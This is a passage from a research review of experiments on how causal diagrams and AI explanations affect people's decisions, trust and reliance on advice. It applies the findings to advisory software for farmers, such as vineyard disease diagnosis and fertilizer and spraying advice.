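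The diagrams may explain the difference. The researchers deliberately drew a simple diagram for Bob's hamburger question, and the best answer combined two of its causes. The later study covered all five questions with two diagrams of up to six factors, so readers had to work out which part applied to each question.

The study mainly tested whether people use a diagram better once they notice gaps in their knowledge. Some participants first explained, step by step, how people develop diabetes and how treatment controls it. They then rated their own understanding lower than before. Those without diabetes went on to get 70.6 per cent right with the diagram and 71.2 per cent without it. The figures were similar after a quiz of 24 true-or-false questions (71.8 per cent with the diagram and 72.7 per cent without it).

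When people first thought about what they already knew, the diagram no longer harmed their decisions, but it did not improve them either. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that people may have found it tiring to use the diagram to fill gaps in their knowledge, or may have decided they did not need it. An adviser who asks a grower "how do you think this works?" before showing a diagram might prevent some mistakes, but on this evidence, leaving the diagram out would work just as well.

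### How much of a model to show

Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, tested whether the trouble comes from showing too much causal information. They compared a large diagram with a small one containing only the causal path to the best answer. The large diagram on body weight was simplified from a British government map of obesity with more than 100 variables. The researchers also drew diagrams for 12 other topics, such as buying a house or raising money for charity, and for an invented contest in which aliens make one another dance faster or slower.

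In some experiments, the full diagram had the relevant path highlighted in orange. In another, the small diagram had two extra variables. The table gives the percentage of people's choices that matched the best answer.

| Topic | No diagram | Relevant path only | Path plus two variables | Path highlighted in full diagram | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 68 | 84 | – | – | 68 |
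| Dancing aliens | – | 81 | – | – | 63 |
| 12 topics | 59 | 73 | – | – | 60 |
| Weight, new participants | 65 | – | – | 76 | 62 |
| 12 topics, new participants | 66 | – | – | 81 | 65 |
| 12 topics, third group | 54 | 75 | 63 | – | 59 |

On real topics, the full diagrams did not help, but they did no detectable harm either. The small diagrams helped even on familiar topics. Adding two variables removed more than half of the benefit, even though the researchers had chosen those variables to help rule out a wrong answer.

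Korshakova and colleagues found a much gentler decline. They gave 598 people diagrams of different sizes on eight everyday topics. Accuracy was 76 per cent with two or five variables and 70 per cent with 11. Their larger diagrams mostly added detail or lengthened causal chains. In *Less is more*, the two added variables could concern one of the wrong answers, so they may have drawn attention to it, as Jane's diagram seems to have done with her friends. If so, accuracy depends less on the number of variables than on whether they make a poor option look relevant.

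In a second experiment, Korshakova and colleagues found that people chose better when a diagram included a feedback loop (74 per cent, against 69 without one). In one loop, staying focused improves time management, which makes it easier to stay focused. Causal graphs have no loops, so the most useful diagram for a reader may differ from the graph an analyst needs.

The small diagrams have a serious drawback as evidence for causal models because someone had to know the best answer before drawing them, and showing only the path to that answer is a strong hint. Part of the improvement may therefore come from people taking the hint rather than understanding causes better. The experiments don't show what happens if a small diagram leads to a bad choice.

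Answers to one question suggest that even a true diagram might lead people away from the more direct action. Daniel wants to lose weight, and in a three-step causal chain, food advertisements affect his diet, which affects his weight. Without a diagram, 96 per cent of people advised him to add vegetables to his recipes and 1 per cent to fast-forward through TV commercials. With the small diagram, 55 per cent chose the vegetables and 44 per cent chose fast-forwarding. The researchers left this question out of the accuracy scores because people could defend either answer. But they also note that, in a single chain of uncertain steps, acting on the direct cause (here, diet) is more likely to succeed.

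### What people ask for

In the last experiment in *Less is more*, 800 people chose how much information they wanted before each of the 12 questions.

| Choice | Share of choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 21% | 65% |
| Just the basics | 42% | 80% |
| The basics plus a little extra | 23% | 77% |
| All the information | 14% | 70% |

The most popular option also had the highest accuracy, and many people therefore judged their needs well. Those who wanted no information or all of it were less accurate. People who said they were more confident about the topics were slightly less accurate overall, and confidence was highest when people had declined a diagram.

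These figures don't show that confident participants would have done better with a diagram, because participants chose how much information to see. The analysis adjusted for differences between people and between topics, but a participant might still have asked for all the information on the topics they personally found hardest. The experiments that assigned diagrams at random are better evidence that small diagrams help.

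Korshakova and Kleinberg (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams*, again studied decisions about managing type 2 diabetes, this time distinguishing what people knew from what they thought they knew. Simpler diagrams led to higher accuracy regardless of prior knowledge. Actual knowledge was associated with better decisions, and perceived knowledge with worse ones. In the 2020 study with the quiz, by contrast, quiz scores were unrelated to decision quality.

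### Conflicting beliefs or irrelevant facts

Kleinberg's group at first attributed the harm to a clash between new information and existing beliefs. The Stevens Institute of Technology said in its news release on the 2020 experiments that people with diabetes "started second-guessing what they knew". The loss of confidence on the weight question fits this account. Simple inattention explains the harm less well, because experienced people in the 2020 experiments spent as long on the questions as inexperienced ones, and anyone who ignored the information should have done as well as people who never saw it.

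But conflicting beliefs can't easily explain the results for the dancing aliens. Nobody has beliefs about them, yet people did 19 percentage points worse with the full diagram than with the small one. Kleinberg and Marsh also argue that a highlighted diagram should be just as hard to reconcile with people's beliefs as an unhighlighted one, since it contains the same facts, but accuracy was 14 to 16 points higher with highlighting. They conclude that people mainly struggle to tell which part of a diagram matters for the decision. The argument is good but not decisive, because participants knew from the instructions that orange marked the most important information. They could have looked for the answer that matched the orange words without reconciling the diagram with their beliefs. Kleinberg still emphasized beliefs when she discussed this research with Medical Xpress (2023), saying that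 they distract people from the causal model in front of them.

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe their thinking to find out why causal information can make decisions less accurate. The 337 participants answered four questions, on body weight, retirement savings and two aspects of diabetes. For each question, they were randomly assigned to see no extra information, a text or a diagram. Accuracy was again lower with causal information, at 53.5 per cent with text and 50.1 per cent with a diagram, compared with 61.6 per cent without either. The replications described here all come from Kleinberg's group.

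People without causal information wrote more about their prior knowledge and experience. Those who mentioned these things, or how feasible an action was, tended to choose better. When people had a diagram, this reasoning no longer predicted accuracy. The paper's abstract links this reasoning to worse decisions, but the main results for diagrams show only that the advantage disappeared.

Participants who had seen information also described how it compared with their own beliefs. With the text, people whose beliefs partly matched it did worse, and people whose beliefs didn't match it at all did better. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a partial match takes the most effort to sort out, while people who disagree completely can ignore the text. With diagrams, neither a partial match nor a complete mismatch predicted accuracy. On the weight question, 67 per cent of the comments described the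 information as fully consistent with the person's beliefs. If the same was true of the people who advised Jane, outright conflict can't have been the usual problem.

The study was exploratory. The researchers found the themes in the same answers they then analysed, and they didn't test what participants knew. The themes may also describe people who would have chosen well or badly anyway.

A diagram can also annoy readers by leaving out something they know. One participant complained that the savings diagram left out the man's appetite for risk and the cost of reducing it. *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger* (Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh, 2022), an earlier paper summarized in *Less is more*, found that people trusted a causal model less if it omitted facts they expected to see, and more if it omitted facts they didn't expect. But omissions can't be the main reason for bad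 decisions, because the smallest diagrams help people most even though they leave out the most. Omissions may matter more for highly educated readers. When people chose their own diagrams, those with graduate education got 65 per cent right with the basic version, compared with 78 or 79 per cent for everyone else.

Some wrong answers reflected preferences rather than misunderstandings. In one question, Robert is at risk of diabetes, and the correct advice is to take medication for his high blood pressure. One participant recommended exercise because "we're overmedicating people". There is no reason to expect a causal diagram to change that preference. But such preferences appeared with and without causal information, so they don't by themselves explain why the information lowered accuracy.

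Irrelevant or weakly relevant facts therefore explain more of the results than conflicting beliefs do, although the two can combine. A reader who knows the topic has more thoughts about each extra arrow in a causal diagram, and so more chances to be misled by it.

Causal information can also supply the one fact that people were missing. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes a well-known problem in which people estimate how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. They tend to overestimate this because they neglect how rare the disease is, but they make the mistake less often if the problem mentions that benign cysts can cause a positive result. People are judging a probability here, not choosing an action, but the added cause is clearly relevant to the answer.

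### Seaweed farmers and wheat growers

Unlike these participants, farmers know their fields, live with the results, and face similar decisions every year. These differences don't guarantee that farmers will use causal information well. Ambuehl and colleagues cite research in which much higher stakes reduced errors of judgement only slightly, if at all, and other research in which results from single sessions often held up over days or weeks.

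Experience can also leave large gaps in people's knowledge. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) reports a field experiment with seaweed farmers. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia*, gives the sample as 232 farmers in Bali. The farmers paid no attention to the size of the pods, which are the pieces of seaweed they plant, although trials suggested that their pod sizes were especially far from the best practice. Access to the trial data didn't change what the farmers did, but summaries that highlighted the relationships they had overlooked did.

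This agrees with the highlighting experiments, and it is more relevant to agronomy because real farmers changed their practice. It also suggests that experienced people can use causal information if it is new to them. Jane's advisers already knew that diet affects weight, whereas the seaweed farmers had not been thinking about pod size. Hanna and colleagues argue that even very experienced people can keep underperforming because they fail to notice important features of data they already have.

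A wheat grower already knows that nitrogen raises yield, so an arrow from one to the other is as uninformative as Jane's. An estimate of how much it would raise yield on a particular field, and whether the gain would cover the cost of the fertilizer, would be more useful. Kleinberg's diagrams mostly showed the direction of effects, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether growers would make good use of an estimate such as "another 40 kg adds half a tonne".

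The experiments give reason to doubt that a grower would benefit from seeing a whole causal graph. The graph for the cotton bollworm has 15 variables. The full diagrams on everyday topics had only 12, and they helped people no more than showing them nothing. To decide whether to spray this week, a grower may need only the pest count, the weather and the expected effect of the spray.

Removing variables from the graph has a drawback that these experiments couldn't measure, because the researchers counted any answer other than their chosen one as a mistake. A farmer may know something that makes the advice wrong. On the vegetable plot from the earlier example, the recommended compost would not be enough if the soil was moist only because of its clay. A diagram with just compost, moisture and yield would be easy to follow but would leave out the clay. An extra variable is worth showing if it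 would change the advice and the farmer can check it.

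## Trust and reliance, in experiments and on farms

A farmer who knows that clay keeps the vegetable plot moist is right to reject the advice to add only 2 units of compost. A developer who counts how many farmers follow the advice would record this as a failure, and so might one who surveys how much farmers trust the software. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers need to know when the advice was right and look separately at how people responded to right and wrong advice.

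### Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust scores don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately. People may give a system a high score simply because it agrees with them.

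To judge whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to compare it with the system's record. If growers believe that the software is right 90 per cent of the time and it is actually right 70 per cent of the time, their trust is 20 percentage points too high. A score of 4 out of 5 for "I trust this system" can't be compared with an accuracy rate in this way, so a rise from 3 to 4 could mean that trust has become better or worse calibrated. Researchers can also test whether people feel more confident about the decisions they get right than about the ones they get wrong.

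The simplest measure of reliance is how often people agree with the advice, but it mixes good decisions with bad ones. It is better to measure over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) separately, although this still counts a person who reached the same answer without help as relying on the system.

To deal with this, 20 of the 22 experiments asked people to decide first, then showed them the advice and let them change their minds. This makes two stricter measures possible:

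- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people corrected by following right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- relative self-reliance = right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

If a grower starts with a wrong answer in 20 cases where the advice is right, and changes it in 12, relative AI reliance is 60 per cent. If the grower starts with a right answer in 10 cases where the advice is wrong, and keeps it in 7, relative self-reliance is 70 per cent. Cases where the grower and the software agreed from the start don't count. One drawback is that people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from a farmer who opens an app because they don't know the answer.

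### Better results without better judgement

Even a rise in correct decisions doesn't prove that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose software gives growers yes-or-no advice on whether to spray in 100 cases and is right in 80. The growers follow 70 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong advice. They make 56 correct decisions by following right advice (0.7 × 80) and 12 by overriding wrong advice (0.6 × 20), for a total of 68.

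Now the developer adds an explanation that raises both rates by 15 percentage points. Growers follow 85 per cent of the right advice and 55 per cent of the wrong advice, and the total rises to 68 + 9 = 77. The table compares this with the results for software that is right in only 40 cases and for an explanation that does improve people's judgement.

| Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions if 80 answers are right | Correct decisions if 40 answers are right |
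|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 68 | 64 |
| Persuades equally in all cases | 85% | 55% | 77 | 61 |
| Helps people tell right from wrong | 85% | 25% | 83 | 79 |

With the persuasive explanation, the gap between the two rates stays at 30 points, so growers are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Raising both rates by d changes the number of correct decisions by d × (right answers − wrong answers). The change is 0.15 × 60 = 9 for the good software, which is right more often than wrong, and 0.15 × −20 = −3 for the bad software, which is wrong more often than right. Growers who always followed the good software would make 80 correct decisions, more than they make with the persuasive explanation.

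The count also gives every mistake the same weight. With the good software, the persuasive explanation leads growers to follow 12 more pieces of right advice and 3 more of wrong advice. If following a piece of wrong advice costs four times what following a piece of right advice gains, the benefit disappears. That could easily happen with pests, because a wrong decision not to spray may lose much of a crop, while a right one saves the price of a treatment.

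### Used cars, puzzles and exam results

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found much the same pattern as with the persuasive explanation. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or judging used cars to decide whether the asking price in each of 16 German listings was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on the photographs and the technical details. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers selected listings so that GPT-5.1 was right 75 per cent of the time.

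Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw a written explanation, some saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the details alone, and some saw both the explanation and the separate verdicts.

| Shown with the overall verdict | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
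| Explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts, each explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for those who also saw the separate verdicts. Across both comparisons, people with explanations followed 74.6 per cent of the right advice, while people without them followed 69.9 per cent. Those with explanations overrode 37.7 per cent of the wrong advice, against 40.0 per cent for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues therefore measured a gain in appropriate reliance, as they define it, but no gain in people's ability to catch errors.

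No group matched the 75 per cent that anyone could have scored by accepting every one of the AI's verdicts. The result also depends on the AI being fairly accurate. If it had been right in only 40 per cent of cases and people had followed it at the same rates, the fullest display would have lowered accuracy from 53.4 to 52.2 per cent.

When the verdict from the photographs matched the one from the technical details, showing people the two verdicts separately made them follow right advice more often (80.0 per cent instead of 70.8) but override wrong advice less often (25.0 per cent instead of 37.5). People apparently took the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same language model and the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. This should worry designers of farm software, because a grower might likewise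 be reassured when a yield forecast and a crop-health map agree, without knowing that both depend on the same satellite image.

A smaller experiment separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to find the missing part of a pattern in up to 16 visual puzzles each. People first answered on their own. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

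| | Correct answers | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. A developer who measured only confidence would have credited the explanation with an improvement that came from the answer. The researchers had told participants that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time, so participants could have expected to do much better by accepting all its answers.

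In a second experiment on the same kind of puzzle, 20 people worked alone and 80 received some form of AI support. Accuracy was 24.6 per cent without support and between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent with it, and nothing added to the AI's answer made a significant difference. People who saw written explanations corrected only 16.2 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw how probable the AI considered each option corrected 37.5 per cent. With only 20 people in each group, even this large difference was not quite statistically significant.

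In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations work better when they are more convincing. The 320 participants predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

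The explanations had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's decisions. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often, while the extremely persuasive ones had no clear effect, perhaps because people found them overdone. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy didn't improve because people also followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones. This happened even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which is faster feedback than farmers get.

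These results are close to the average for the field. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from 27 articles. People with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no AI support by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people with the advice alone by only 0.09. In the used-car experiment, where individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations would be about one percentage point.

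Even that estimate may be too high, because studies with a high risk of bias found larger benefits. Their gain over advice alone was 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which was not significantly different from zero. The analysis covers only decisions between fixed options, such as pass or fail, so it provides little evidence about advice on quantities, such as how much nitrogen to spread, which a farmer can follow in part.

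### Trust and the decisions that follow

Even if explanations do little for accuracy, they might be worth having for the trust they create. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate, but explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. The correlation also doesn't show whether the systems deserved the trust.

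More trust can improve one kind of decision while making another worse. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment with an assistant that answers questions about an AI's advice. People who trusted the system more were more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the advice was right, but less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. A farm-software company that measured only trust would count higher trust as progress and miss the worse decisions.

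### Evidence that people can check

One of Cohen's experiments went against the trend. The researchers gave 80 people ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose questions that ChatGPT-5 answered correctly 60 per cent of the time. Each group of 20 saw the AI's answers alone or with one kind of additional information.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Total correct |
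|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the AI's own explanations, people agreed with more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, as in the last row of the spraying example. The group also did better than the AI alone. The gain in accuracy is statistically clear, but the gain in corrections is less certain because the paper reports identical test results for corrections and accuracy, which suggests a copying error.

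A likely reason for the difference between the two tasks is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question in front of them. A careful reader can notice when an explanation relies on an assumption that isn't in the question. A description of a visual pattern is harder to check. Mishra and colleagues similarly attribute their own results to explanations that described how the AI had reached its verdict but provided no new evidence about the car. Being able to check an explanation can't be the only factor, though, since readers could also check the expert's explanations and benefited much less from them.

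Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, looked separately at how people use explanations and evidence. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the uncertainty. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

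People used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, and neither type of explanation changed these rates significantly. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68 per cent of their decisions and the explanation in 52 per cent. Explanations did reduce how much people read. Of those without one, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups given explanations. People can therefore save time by reading an explanation instead of the evidence, but this is risky if the explanation is inaccurate.

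Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to assess the AI's output successfully. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show it, because every group had the documents. Some of the paper's correlations with trust also probably have the wrong sign. Across all participants, people with more trust used more of the AI's verdicts (a correlation of 0.43), but the reported correlation within each of the three groups is negative. Both could be true only if the groups had differed greatly in trust and in how often they used the verdicts, and they did not. In the remaining correlations, people with more trust used explanations somewhat more and evidence somewhat less.

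Some participants treated numbers in the documents as a sign of a respectable source, although the researchers had removed the sources' names. Farmers could likewise trust a language model's advice because it contains numbers, but a model can write "0.6 t/ha more grain" without any estimate behind it.

People also need a reason to check what an AI tells them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to use an AI's advice to predict which university students would drop out. They hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 per cent of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

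People were probably less careless than the hidden instruction suggests. It came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people took about 46 per cent less time when the AI agreed with them. Growers are therefore less likely to read the reason for advice that matches their own plan than for advice that contradicts it, even when the plan and the advice are both wrong.

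### Would causal reasons be easier to check?

A causal reason can make advice easier to check if it names a condition that the farmer can observe. If the reason is "Your sandy soil gets no manure, so the wheat is short of nitrogen", a grower who spread manure in autumn can tell that the advice doesn't fit the field. Suppose the software recommends more nitrogen on 100 fields and is wrong on 20, all of which had manure that was missing from the records. Without an explanation, growers follow the advice on 8 of these 20 fields, as in the spraying example. Suppose that with the reason, half of those 8 growers notice the mistake, and growers still follow the advice on 68 of the other 80 fields, as before. They then make 68 + 16 = 84 correct decisions, compared with 77 for an explanation that only persuades.

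A causal estimate alone would not have this effect. "On fields like yours, another 40 kg adds half a tonne" may be sound, but the grower can't confirm it by looking at the field. A reason can also be checkable without being causal. A feature score, for example, can reveal that the software relied on an outdated soil test. A good causal model adds knowledge of which facts would change the effect of the action, and so which ones are worth checking.

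Checking can also go wrong when the advice is right but the reason is false. A grower who tested the reason and found it false might reject a remedy that would have saved the crop. Such cases may be common. In the repair tasks of the ACED benchmark, only 55 per cent of the fixes that worked came with a correct causal explanation. Raees and Papangelis describe research that extends the measures of reliance to these cases. To detect such mistaken rejections in a trial, researchers would have to record separately whether the advice was right and whether its reason was.

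None of the experiments in this section varied causal content. Mishra and colleagues varied whether people saw explanations and separate verdicts. Cohen and colleagues varied the kind of support, Marusich and colleagues the tone, and Warren and colleagues whether the explanation was about the verdict or the uncertainty. Spillner and colleagues showed the same feature scores as highlighting, as a chart or as text. Haag compared feature scores, similar examples and counterfactual explanations, and found no significant difference between them. These studies therefore did not test the reasonable hypothesis that causal reasons improve reliance by making advice easier to check.

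In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people relied on advice more appropriately when they had to think before seeing it or could get a second opinion. Explanations based on similar examples or feature scores had no effect. An adviser could prompt this thinking by asking a farmer "What would you do with this field?" before showing the recommendation.

### Agronomists in Portuguese vineyards

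Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used laypeople with no professional stake in the task. In *Design Principles for Explainable AI in Smart Farming*, Sequeira (2025) instead studied how agronomists respond to prototype software that diagnoses vine diseases from photographs. Sequeira developed it with a winegrowers' association in Palmela, Portugal.

The participants saw three versions of the software, in an order that varied by person. One gave only a diagnosis. Another added a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced the software, and the third added photographs of similar cases. Participants clearly preferred the similar cases, which they found more intuitive and direct. With this version, 33 per cent recognized that a diagnosis was wrong, a higher share than with either of the other versions.

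This fits the idea that people benefit from explanations they can check. An agronomist can compare a diseased leaf with photographs of similar cases, whereas a heatmap shows only which parts of the image influenced the software's result. Similar cases help to identify a disease, but they don't show what caused it or whether a treatment would work.

The sample was small, and even with the best version, two thirds of the participants failed to recognize the error. Appropriate reliance also requires accepting correct diagnoses, and a display that made agronomists doubt every diagnosis would help them catch more errors too. A larger study would therefore have to report how often people accepted correct diagnoses with each version. Sequeira recommends testing how explanations affect the accuracy of diagnoses in real vineyards.

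In design sessions and while thinking aloud as they used the software, the agronomists valued tools that offer a second opinion and support their own investigation instead of giving final answers. Sequeira also concludes that designers should prioritize actionable advice over explanation for its own sake. These findings are useful evidence of what professionals want, but they don't establish that software built this way leads to better decisions.

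### What farmers do with advice

In the field experiment with Indonesian seaweed farmers, summaries of trial results changed what farmers did, while access to the data alone did not. But all the farmers' information came from real trials, so the experiment couldn't show whether a good summary would also help them reject bad advice.

Measuring that on a farm is difficult because nobody sees the harvest that the other decision would have produced. Uptake, the share of farmers who follow the advice, is easy to count, but it has the same weakness as agreement in the laboratory. Researchers can't deliberately give farmers wrong advice, as they can with used-car prices in an experiment.

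Some farm advice proves right or wrong within days. The Greek sowing maps depended on temperature forecasts, and farmers could have learned within ten days whether the soil had stayed warm. Researchers could give some cotton growers only the map's colour and others the reason as well, such as "the soil should stay above 18°C for the next ten days". With thermometers in the fields, they could count how often each group sowed after correct forecasts and after wrong ones. A grower whose field lies in a cold hollow might use the reason to decide to wait. If the reason just made all growers sow more readily, both rates would rise, as they did in the used-car experiment. The researchers would also need to record when the shared machinery was available.

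Farmers may also want advice about selling their crops rather than growing them. *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026), a November article from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) on what farmers value from digital advice, indicates this priority in its title. A farmer who shares it would care more about when and where to sell maize than about why it needs nitrogen. A causal explanation of yield could be true, clear and easy to check, and still be of little interest to that farmer.

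The article's photograph shows an agent of the company Crop2Cash in Oyo State, Nigeria, helping a farmer access digital services on a basic mobile phone. The phone's screen is too small for a SHAP chart or a causal graph. When an agent passes on the advice, the farmer may judge the agent more than the software.

Trust can depend more on who made the software than on how well its output is explained. Atf and Lewis describe a project in which Vienna residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculation made little difference to the residents, who trusted the tool largely because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company. Farmers have similar reasons to be wary when a seed or pesticide company provides the advice, and a causal graph would not remove the conflict of interest.

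Even so, developers of farm software often assume that explanations will lead to trust, and that trust will lead to adoption. The cotton researchers expected their evaluation to have this effect but didn't measure whether it did. Sequeira likewise hopes that farmers will understand the vineyard software's results, trust them and adopt the technology more widely. Sequeira's study measured trust, mental effort and satisfaction in a controlled setting, but not whether anyone went on using the software.

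Sequeira's own list of obstacles to new farm technology includes cost, poor infrastructure, lack of training, concerns about who owns the data, and limited access to advisory services. An explanation would leave much of this unsolved. Seeing similar leaves may persuade a grower who doubts a diagnosis, but it won't help one who can't afford the treatment or has no signal in the vineyard.
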